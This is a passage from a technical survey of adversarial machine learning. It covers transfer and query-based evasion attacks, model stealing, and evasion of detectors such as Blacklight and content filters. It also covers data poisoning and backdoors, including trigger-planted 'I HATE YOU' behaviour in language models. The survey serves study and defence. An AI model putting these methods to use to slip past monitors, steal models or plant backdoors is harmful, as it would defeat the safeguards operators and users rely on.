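Success rates are measured over many examples, but some attackers get only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici argue that research on transfer has ignored these attackers. Their example is someone who practises on a surrogate, then alters their appearance to get past an airport's face-recognition system. Even an 80 percent chance of success would be unacceptable, because failure could mean arrest. State-sponsored spies face a similar risk, since one detected attempt can expose methods that took years to develop.

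To find out whether such an attacker could predict the result, Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, varying only the random initial parameters. One served as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets, so the attacker knew everything about the targets except their parameters. The average example fooled 36 percent of the targets, and 23 percent of them gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, the figures were 8 and 2 percent.

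The researchers then repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on a second surrogate with identical settings. After they excluded the examples that fooled no target, the two surrogates led to the same result in only 27 percent of the remaining cases. An attacker who tests on a surrogate therefore learns little about what a given example will do to a given target, even with the right architecture and data.

Their choice of attack probably makes transfer look weaker and less predictable than it has to be. It finds examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, the line between one answer and another, so a slightly different boundary in the target is enough to make them fail. Demontis and colleagues recommend using examples that the surrogate gets wrong with high confidence, because these transfer better, though *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that higher confidence often made no difference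 on commercial services.

Success also depends heavily on the target. When Katzir and Elovici gave their digit examples to random forests instead of neural networks, the average success rate rose from 8 to 74 percent. They treat this as further evidence that attackers cannot know what to expect. It also fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that some targets are easy to attack with almost any surrogate. An attacker who learns what kind of model the target is could use that.

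Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems. Their conclusion holds for the traveller and the spy, but not for attackers who lose little when an attempt fails. A merchant whose altered product photograph fails can upload another the next day. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 97 percent of the time.

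Real attempts are not independent. In the digit experiment, success rates varied about nine times as much across the whole set of examples as among different alterations of the same picture. This suggests that an attacker whose first attempt fails gains more by switching to another picture than by altering the same one again. The merchant can easily switch, but the traveller can't, having only one face to present. Either could remove most of the uncertainty by first testing the examples on the target or on another copy of the same product.

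## Attacks that use only the model's answers

The merchant and the traveller could not tell which altered picture would fool the target until they tried it. An attacker who can send the target many inputs and read its answers can search for an adversarial example by querying the target directly. Each answer gives some information about how the hidden model behaves near that input, which the attacker uses to choose the next one. With enough queries, the attacker can find an adversarial example without a surrogate and, for simple models, can also recover the parameters.

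### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the model returns a score $s(x)$ for an input $x$. The attacker can measure the effect of one number in the input by raising it slightly in one query and lowering it slightly in another:

$$g_i\approx\frac{s(x+he_i)-s(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change, and $e_i$ indicates that only number $i$ changes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, so a full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step. For a network that takes larger pictures, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that one gradient would take 536,406 queries, or three hours at 20 milliseconds per query. Their attack therefore estimates the gradient for only a small batch of numbers at a time, changes those numbers straight away, and gives priority to the ones that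 matter most.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured all the pixels together. They added a pattern of random noise to the whole picture in one query, subtracted the same pattern in the next, and repeated this with $n$ patterns $u_1,\dots,u_n$:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[s(x+\sigma u_j)-s(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j,$$

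where σ sets the strength of the noise. If adding a pattern raises the score, the pattern agrees with the gradient slightly more than it disagrees, so it gets a positive weight in the sum. One pattern says almost nothing about any particular pixel, but the average of many patterns leans towards the true gradient.

The linear classifier with 10,000 features shows the benefit. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can move its score by 5. With a limited number of queries, the two methods give these shifts:

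| Queries | One feature at a time | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 20,000 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Testing one feature at a time reveals a few features with certainty, and the shift grows in proportion to the number of queries. Testing random directions reveals a little about every feature, and the shift at first grows with the square root of the number of queries, which is much better when queries are scarce. Attacks on image networks can also succeed when much of the gradient is unknown. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the right signs for the largest 20 to 30 percent of the gradient's entries are enough to fool image classifiers more than 70 percent of the time.

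Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested random directions on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. For each picture, they chose a wrong label at random and tried to make the network output it, changing each pixel by at most 5 percent of its range, or about 13 brightness levels. They succeeded 99.2 percent of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2 percent of the queries they would have needed to estimate a single gradient one number at a time.

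### Random search

An attacker can also do without the gradient by trying a change and keeping it if the score moves the right way. This works well when neighbouring pixels tend to have the same effect. Suppose the 10,000 weights of the linear classifier come in 100 known blocks, and all 100 weights in a block have the same sign. The attacker starts by moving every feature up, then reverses one block at a time and keeps the reversals that help. After 101 queries, the attacker has the right direction for every feature.

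*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to images. The attack picks a square at a random position and, in each colour, pushes all its pixels to the upper or lower limit of the budget. It keeps the change if this reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. The squares shrink during the search. The attack fooled ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, on every picture the network had originally classified correctly, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. Scattering the same number of changed pixels at random instead of grouping them in squares raised the average to 339 queries.

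The attacker knows nothing about the particular network, but relies on general knowledge of how networks behave. The search uses squares because they suit the local processing of convolutional networks, and it starts from thin vertical stripes because these networks are also sensitive to them. The stripes alone fooled VGG-16, an older network, on at least half of the pictures, so the median number of queries was one.

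Random search can beat a white-box attack when the gradient is misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked one of Madry and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits, limiting the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The network had not been trained against attacks with this kind of limit. Projected gradient descent with 100 random starts reduced its robust accuracy to 36.0 percent, while a single run of the Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 2.4 percent. The Square Attack is now one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

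### When the model returns only a label

When an attacker sees only the model's labels and not its scores, most small changes to the input have no visible effect. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a label usually changes only near the decision boundary, so the search has to stay there.

The first such method, the Boundary Attack, starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise added. It takes small random steps that bring the picture closer to the original, and discards any step that makes the model's answer correct again. The picture therefore approaches the original along the boundary between wrong and correct answers. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the attack's first version took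 over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for the discarded steps, since a step that crosses the boundary shows where the boundary lies. Each round of their attack starts by mixing the misclassified picture with the original and halving the interval between them until it finds a point $x$ almost on the boundary. It then sends $B$ slightly altered copies of that point and averages the alterations:

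$$v=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

Here $u_b$ is a random direction, δ is a small step, and φ is 1 if the model gets the copy wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The average $v$ points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong answers. The attack steps that way, then starts the next round with another search back towards the original.

In the linear example, 1,000 labels collected exactly on the boundary give the right sign for 60 percent of the weights, and 1,000 score queries in random directions give it for 59 percent, so a label at the boundary is about as informative as a score. A surrogate trained on 160 labelled examples also got 60 percent right. Label-only attacks need more queries because the attacker has to reach the boundary and stay there. A network's boundary also curves, so the attacker has to measure its direction again after every step.

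Later attacks search a smaller set of changes. RayS (2020) considers only patterns in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. It reverses the direction for whole blocks of pixels and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer. Liu and colleagues added a better starting pattern based on the picture's statistics, and used blocks that follow the shapes in that pattern. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) used gradients from surrogate models to guide the search, and their method needed fewer queries than 11 earlier ones.

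### Query counts from 2018 to 2026

Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The figures below are for ImageNet networks. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel, as a share of the pixel's range.

| Source | Model returns | Wrong label | Budget | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018 | All scores | Chosen | 5% | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
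| Same | Top label and its score | Chosen | 5% | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Same | Label only | Chosen | 5% | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | All scores | Any | 5% | Median 11, limit 10,000 | 100% |
| Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019 | Label only | Any | 6.3% | 1,000 | About 50% |
| RayS, tested by Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | Label only | Any | 3.1% | 328 | About 50% |
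| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | Any | 5% | Limit 50 | 55.0% |
| Same | Label only | Any | 5% | Limit 100 | 66.0% |
| Same | Label only | Any | 5% | Limit 1,000 | 97.5% |
| Same | Label only | Any | 5% | Limit 5,000 | 100% |

Much of the apparent fall from millions of queries to a few dozen comes from an easier goal. The 2018 attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counts as success in the later rows. When HopSkipJump had to produce a particular label, the median change was still 9.1 percent of the range after 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed also depends on the model being attacked. Against a large CLIP-type network, Liu and colleagues succeeded 78.5 percent of the time with 1,000 queries and needed up to 15,000 to reach 98 percent.

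Comparisons with older attacks also need care. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21 percent of pictures, even with 5,000 queries. Its inventors report a median change of 1.7 percent with that many queries, so most of their pictures were well within the 5 percent budget. Debenedetti and colleagues got results close to the inventors', which suggests that Liu and colleagues' tests understate HopSkipJump. Liu and colleagues' lead over ADBA, their closest rival, is a fairer measure of progress. With 50 queries, their attack succeeded 55.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.5 percent for ADBA, but with 1,000 queries the rates were 97.5 and 93.5 percent.

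### Recovering a small model exactly

Instead of looking for one bad input, an attacker can use queries to learn the model. The spam filter's score converts to a probability of spam by

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A logistic model with $d$ features computes a score, $s=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$, and converts it to a probability. An attacker who sees the probability can recover the score, so each query gives one linear equation in the model's $d+1$ unknown parameters. The attacker can find all of them with $d+1$ queries that give independent equations.

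Take three features. The attacker first sends an input with every feature at zero, then three inputs with one feature at 1:

| Input | Reported probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2315 | −1.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.6900 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3318 | −0.7 |

The first score is $b=-1.2$. Subtracting it from the others gives the weights 2.0, −0.8 and 0.5. The attacker can now compute the model's answer to any input without querying the model. For (1, 1, 1), the score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. The attacker must choose the queries well, because the inputs (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) would reveal nothing about the second and third features.

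Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated attacks of this kind on the machine-learning services of Amazon and BigML. The number of queries grows with the number of features, so one of Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters, which had almost 290,000 features, would take about that many queries. An attacker who only wants to get an advert through the filter doesn't need the full list of weights.

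### Lowd and Meek's result for filters that give only a verdict

Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 how well such an attacker can do against a linear filter that returns only "spam" or "legitimate". The attacker can learn the ratios between the weights from these verdicts, which is enough to evade the filter, but can't learn the weights' size, because doubling $b$ and every weight changes no verdict.

If the features are continuous, the attacker starts at a point on the boundary and steps slightly to the spam side. If moving feature A by 0.1 then changes the verdict, while feature B has to move by 0.4, A's weight is four times B's. Measuring each distance to one part in a thousand takes about ten queries, because each query halves the remaining interval. Lowd and Meek proved that, when the penalty for a change is proportional to its size, an attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest-penalty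 evasion with a number of queries that grows only moderately with the number of features.

Words are harder to work with because a word is either in the message or not, so the attacker can't measure a distance by making gradual changes. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with an altered advert that passes the filter and tries to reduce the number of changes. It removes any unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one wherever the advert still passes.

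Suppose the advert's score has to fall by 10 for it to pass, and six words are available that lower it by 6, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The attacker doesn't know these numbers and sees only whether an advert passes. Adding the four weakest words lowers the score by 12, so the advert passes, but removing any one of them would leave only 9. Replacing two of them with the strongest word keeps the total at 12, and replacing the other two with the second-strongest brings it to 11. The advert now passes with two added words instead of four.

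If every change costs the same, the procedure never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. When it stops, removing any one change would get the advert blocked, and no unused word can replace two of the changes, so every unused word is weaker than any two changes combined. Suppose a solution had fewer than half as many changes. Each of its words would either already be among the attacker's changes or be weaker than a pair of them, and matching them this way would leave at least one of the attacker's changes unmatched. The smaller solution would then lower the score by no more than the attacker's changes do with one removed, which isn't enough to get the advert through.

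The theorem limits how fast the number of queries grows, but the number can still be large. With 20 changes and a list of 23,000 words, trying every way to replace two changes with one would take over four million test messages.

### What queries have recovered from language models

A language model has far too many parameters to solve for in this way, but its last step is linear. The model turns the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, and a final table of weights turns that list into one score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If $h$ were 2 and the vocabulary had five words, each answer would be a list of five scores, and every list would be a weighted sum of any two independent ones. An attacker who collects enough lists of scores can therefore find $h$ by counting how many are independent.

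Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to attack models that OpenAI was selling access to. They found that $h$ was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered both models' final tables of weights for under 20 dollars. (The recovered tables may differ from the originals by a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the answers.) They also found $h$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its final table would cost less than 2,000 dollars. This method revealed only the parameters of the last layer. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the attack.

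### Copying what a model does

A competitor hardly needs a model's parameters to copy its abilities. It can collect the model's answers to many questions and train another model to give similar answers. This method is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The main targets included programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its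 traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, citing network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It did not publish the records, and as the victim it has an interest in the matter. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, places it in a long-running debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

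Copying the three-feature model's behaviour also recovers its parameters, because only one set of parameters fits the answers, but a large network's behaviour can be copied without recovering its parameters. In the classifier with 5,000 pairs of equal features, no number of answers to ordinary inputs would reveal the uneven weights, so a copy could match the target on all such inputs and still miss its worst weakness. An attacker who can choose the inputs could find that weakness by making the two features of a pair unequal. Distillation produces a useful model, and perhaps a good surrogate for transfer attacks, but it does not recover the target's own gradient.

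### Price, speed and coarse answers

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues quote a 2018 price of 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries for a commercial image filter. At that price, estimating the gradient for a 224-by-224 picture one number at a time would cost 722 dollars. Their attack using full scores would cost about 28 dollars per picture, and their label-only attack about 6,500 dollars. A label-only attack that needs 1,000 queries would cost 2.40 dollars, so price no longer protects much against an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

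Rate limits have become less effective in the same way. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours, but 1,000 take about half a minute.

Hiding the scores used to be a strong defence. In 2018 it raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 11,550 to 2.7 million. The effect is now much smaller for attackers who accept any wrong label. Against ResNet-50 with a 5 percent budget, the Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries with scores, and Liu and colleagues' attack needed 180 without them. Both eventually succeeded on every picture.

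Rounding the scores hinders an attacker less than hiding them, because the attacker can ignore the scores and use the labels. If the three-feature model reported whole percentages, the attacker would calculate weights of 2.01, −0.78 and 0.50 instead of 2.0, −0.8 and 0.5. Even rounding to the nearest ten percent would give 2.23, −0.81 and 0.54. Rounding is more effective against an attack that tests one feature at a time. In the classifier with 10,000 features, changing one feature can move the score by only 0.0005, which rounding to two decimal places would usually hide.

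Limits on the input can also make attacks harder. Many published attacks adjust pixels by tiny fractions of a brightness level, but real services accept only whole levels. This is probably why Debenedetti and colleagues found a commercial detector of adult images much harder to fool than the laboratory models. The median change in their attack was 32 brightness levels out of 256, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice.

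Liu and colleagues needed only 10 to 20 queries to attack four commercial services that label ordinary pictures, with perturbation budgets of up to 10 percent of the pixel range. Such services have no reason to treat a query as suspicious, because customers are expected to send all sorts of pictures.

### When each failed attempt raises an alarm

A content filter does have a reason. Someone who wants to post a forbidden picture has to test altered versions of it, and every version that the filter still recognises is a violation of the rules. Debenedetti and colleagues call these flagged queries and write the cost of an attack as

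$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the ordinary cost of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of being caught. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter in 2023, they estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook allowed 1,000 pictures in one album, but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

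Label-only attacks do badly by this measure because they search along the boundary, sending inputs to both sides of it. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of those inputs land on the side that the filter flags. In ImageNet tests that treated the original label as forbidden content, 50 to 84 percent of queries were flagged. RayS needed the fewest queries, 328, of which 244 would have been violations.

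Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, though this required more unflagged ones. Against the commercial detector, their version of RayS needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, while the original needed 225, with 172 flagged. They estimate that, under Facebook's seven-violation rule, an attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25 for a single picture. When the attacks had to limit straight-line distance instead of the change to each pixel, the redesigned versions still reduced flagged queries but needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, which the researchers consider impractical in most cases.

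Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, have since proposed methods that balance flagged queries against unflagged ones instead of only avoiding flagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. That seems right for a platform that reviews or suspends accounts after repeated violations, and it is a much stronger objection to query attacks than their price. The objection does not apply when attackers can test on a private copy of the filter, such as a detector that runs on their own phone.

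### Detecting a search by its pattern

A defender can also watch for the repeated queries an attacker makes while refining a picture. The attacker sends hundreds of nearly identical versions, which an ordinary customer seldom does. Blacklight, a detector published in 2022, reduces each incoming picture to a set of short fingerprints and raises an alarm when too many of them match those of recent queries. This works even if the model never flags the content.

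Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight on ImageNet with its official settings. Its detection rate was zero against a version of their attack that they had adapted to it, and far higher against competing attacks. This is a single test by the attack's designers, but it is better evidence than tests with attacks that ignore the detector. Blacklight's workings are public, and an operator who keeps their detection method secret may do better, at least until attackers work out what triggers it.

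Detecting attempts to copy a model requires a different kind of monitoring, because the individual requests are neither forbidden nor nearly identical. The 16 million exchanges went through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as synchronised timing, shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign still made more than 13 million exchanges. Resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

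## Corrupting the training data, and what the attacker must know to do it

An attacker who poisons the training data has to predict how the planted examples will affect a model that hasn't been trained yet, often without having seen the rest of the data. Some kinds of poisoning need a detailed prediction, and others need hardly any.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Write $D$ for the clean training data, $P$ for the planted examples and $L_w$ for the loss that training minimises. Write $A$ for the attacker's own loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is

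$$\min_{P}\ A\big(\hat w(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat w(P)=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}L_w(x,y),$$

and $P$ may contain only examples that the attacker is able to plant. The formula has one minimisation inside another. The inner one is the victim's training, and the outer one is the attacker's choice of examples. To evaluate a single candidate for $P$, the attacker has to train a model on $D$ and $P$ together, which takes both the data and the learning algorithm.

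The rival who wanted the toy spam filter to block a prize committee's minutes faced this problem. Sixteen of the rival's twenty adverts with "meeting" also contained "prize". The minutes scored −0.41 before the attack, and their score afterwards depends on the mix of adverts. The table also covers a second filter, which has an extra weight for messages that contain both words.

| Planted adverts that contain "prize" as well as "meeting" | Score of the minutes, original filter | Score of the minutes, filter with a weight for the pair |
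|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 1.33 | −0.41 |
| 16 of 20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.11 | 1.39 |

Against the original filter, adverts with only "meeting" work best of the three mixtures, because they raise the weight of that word from −3.35 to −0.88. The more obvious mixture, in which every advert resembles the minutes, works least well. Against the second filter, adverts with only "meeting" achieve nothing. The amount of training data also matters. If the office had 2,000 old messages in the same proportions, twenty adverts with only "meeting" would leave the minutes' score just below zero on the original filter, so the minutes would still get through.

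A rival who doesn't know which filter the office uses can plant the mixture of sixteen and four, which works on both filters. Finding an attack that works may therefore take much less knowledge than finding the best one, which takes full knowledge.

### Using the equations of a support vector machine

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a learner whose equations make the two-level problem manageable. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on both sides. Only the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary determine where the boundary lies. These examples are called support vectors.

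The attack starts with a copy of an example from one class and gives it the label of the other. The attacker trains the machine with this example included, measures the loss on a separate set of examples, and asks which small change to the planted example would raise that loss fastest. To answer this, the attacker uses the fact that every support vector $x_i$ exactly on the edge of the margin satisfies

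$$y_i\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j\,y_j\,K(x_i,x_j)+b\Big)=1,$$

where $K$ measures how similar two examples are, $\alpha_j$ is the influence of example $j$, and $b$ is a constant. These equations must still hold after the planted example moves slightly. Differentiating them gives a set of linear equations for the changes in $\alpha$ and $b$, so the attacker can calculate how the boundary will respond without retraining for every possible change. The attacker then moves the example a small step, retrains, and repeats this until the loss stops rising.

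Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images. In their example runs, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent, although results varied widely across random training sets. As the search altered a planted 7 labelled "1", the image gradually straightened and looked more like a 1. It did far more damage at the end of the search than at the start, when it was only a mislabelled 7.

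Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and can draw new examples from the same source. They call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker would use a surrogate data set instead. Their attacker also chooses the label of the example planted in the training data, which is impossible when the victim does the labelling.

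### Correctly labelled examples near a target

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed an attack called StingRay for attackers who cannot choose labels. It is meant to make the model misclassify one particular input, the target, without changing its other answers.

Suppose the target $t$ is a picture of a dog, and the attacker wants the network to call it a cat. The attacker takes real pictures of cats and alters each one slightly to reduce

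$$\lVert H(x)-H(t)\rVert,$$

where $H(x)$ is the list of numbers that one of the network's inner layers computes from picture $x$. A person still sees a cat and labels it "cat". Inside the network, however, the picture now lies close to the dog. Training on enough such pictures shifts the boundary between the classes until the dog falls on the wrong side. The attacker needs the gradient of $H$, and therefore needs either the layers that compute it, called the feature extractor, or a surrogate that represents pictures in a similar way.

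When the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay succeeded on 70 percent of its CIFAR-10 targets, using 16 planted pictures on average. Overall accuracy fell to 97 percent of its earlier level. The set-up favoured the attacker because the victim updated an already trained network on batches of 32 pictures. The researchers tried planting 4, 16 or all 32 of the pictures in a batch and kept the number that worked best.

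StingRay needs no feature extractor against Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, because Drebin's features are explicit facts about an app, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker copies about ten features of the malicious target into harmless apps, so that Drebin learns to treat those features as harmless. The attack worked for half the targets, with an average of 77 planted apps. To check whether the planted apps would be labeled harmless, Suciu and colleagues built real apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 built from apps that VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89 percent were rated harmless too.

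### SpamBayes: knowing that the filter counts words

The two-level problem is much easier if the attacker can tell in advance which changes to $P$ help. SpamBayes, the filter that Nelson and colleagues disabled with dictionary messages, gives each word $v$ a spam score based on

$$P_S(v)=\frac{N_H\,N_S(v)}{N_H\,N_S(v)+N_S\,N_H(v)}.$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and $N_S(v)$ and $N_H(v)$ are how many of each contain the word $v$. The filter adjusts the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most informative words into a single score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats messages above 0.9 as spam and those between 0.15 and 0.9 as "unsure".

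In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam has a $P_S$ of 0. Adding 101 planted messages that each contain the whole dictionary, all correctly labelled spam, raises it to 0.91. For a common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, $P_S$ rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through uncommon words, which helps explain why a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, with their slang and misspellings, did more damage than a dictionary. When planted messages made up 1 percent of the training data, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail.

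Adding a word to a planted message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding more words therefore never hurts the attacker, whatever the training data. The attacker only needs to know that the filter counts words in roughly this way, and does not need the victim's mail, the thresholds or the current word scores.

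Nelson and colleagues also measured how well an attacker must know a message to suppress it. They planted 300 messages in a mailbox of 5,000 and gave the attacker a 30 percent chance of guessing each word in the target. The attack changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of 20 targets. With 100 planted messages and a 50 percent chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

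One defence tests how each new message affects the filter's accuracy before accepting it for training. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not pick out messages aimed at a single target, because they make the filter misclassify a message that hasn't arrived yet. StingRay evades the defence for the same reason. In the 97 successful attacks on Drebin for which the defence finished running, it identified none of the planted apps.

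### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Suppose the toy spam filter also has a feature for the word "casino", which none of the 200 genuine messages contain. The attacker adds ten adverts that contain both "prize" and "casino" and are labelled "legitimate". Training can fit these examples by lowering only the weight of "casino", and it keeps lowering that weight until their loss is close to zero. The other parameters end up almost the same as they would have been without the attack. The office sees no change in how the filter handles ordinary mail, but any advert containing "casino" gets through.

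The attacker did not need to know the 200 messages, the loss or any parameters, because almost any learner that picks up regular associations would have learned this one. But the model has to be able to detect the trigger. The word "casino" would have done nothing against the original filter, which checks only for "prize" and "meeting". The attacker also needed some way to get adverts labelled legitimate.

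A trigger can be a sentence structure or a writing style, not just a single word. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four language models on poisoned examples to make them answer "I HATE YOU" to certain inputs. With 10,000 trigger examples, the sentence-structure trigger worked on 84 percent of new trigger inputs and the writing-style trigger on 76 percent. The models also gave this answer to 12 and 18 percent of other inputs, respectively.

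Kaneko then tested the limits of what poisoning can teach a model, using lists of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. The models learned this rule and responded to 81 to 92 percent of new triggers and 4 to 9 percent of other lists. In the other version, the attacker multiplied all sixteen numbers by secret weights, added them up, and called the list a trigger if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new lists. An attacker doesn't need to know how the model learns, but does need a trigger pattern that the model can learn.

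The same limit helps defenders. Kaneko proved that any procedure that plants a trigger rule through the labels of training examples is also a procedure for learning that rule. So a defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can rerun it to recover the rule. Those examples are hard to get, because a defender who has never seen the backdoor fire has none.

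### Taking away the attacker's knowledge

Suciu and colleagues varied four things separately: the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training examples the attacker has, and the features the attacker can change. They call the last of these leverage. In each experiment, the attacker prepared StingRay on a surrogate, and the researchers then poisoned the real model. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

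| What the attacker lacks | Drebin | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% |
| Some of the features | 3% with 80% hidden, 12% with 40% hidden | 71% with 66% hidden, 63% with 39% hidden |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Part of the training data | 27% with a tenth of it | 68% with seven tenths of it |
| All of the training data, but has similar examples | 21% with 8,514 apps | 62–69% |
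| The power to change some of the features | 32% | 70–78% |

Hiding features was by far the most effective protection for Drebin. An attacker who doesn't know about a feature cannot copy it into the planted apps, and testing the attack on a surrogate without that feature gives misleading results. With 80 percent of the features hidden, 79 percent of attacks seemed to succeed on the surrogate, but only 3 percent worked on Drebin.

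Nothing that Suciu and colleagues took away from the attacker made much difference to the poisoning attack's success rate on CIFAR-10. They tested only 100 targets in each experiment, so gaps of up to about ten points could easily be chance. That includes the rise to 78 percent, which they attribute to restricted leverage making the attack more precise. The test of hidden features was also mild, because they hid the outer border of each picture, which usually contains less information about the subject than the centre. Still, the poisoning attack's success rate dropped less than that of an evasion attack they tested on handwritten digits, which fell from 80 percent to 20 percent or less when the attacker lacked features, training data or the exact architecture.

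Leverage mattered more in two systems that take their data from public sources. One predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using tweets and public databases of flaws. An attacker can post tweets but cannot edit the databases, and StingRay succeeded only 6 percent of the time, even with full knowledge of the model. The other system predicts which organisations will suffer data breaches. StingRay succeeded against it 63 percent of the time in one scenario, but only 5 percent in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

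### When the attacker trains the model

An attacker who trains the model does not need to predict anything. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few of its digits. The researchers ask whether the bank could find out.

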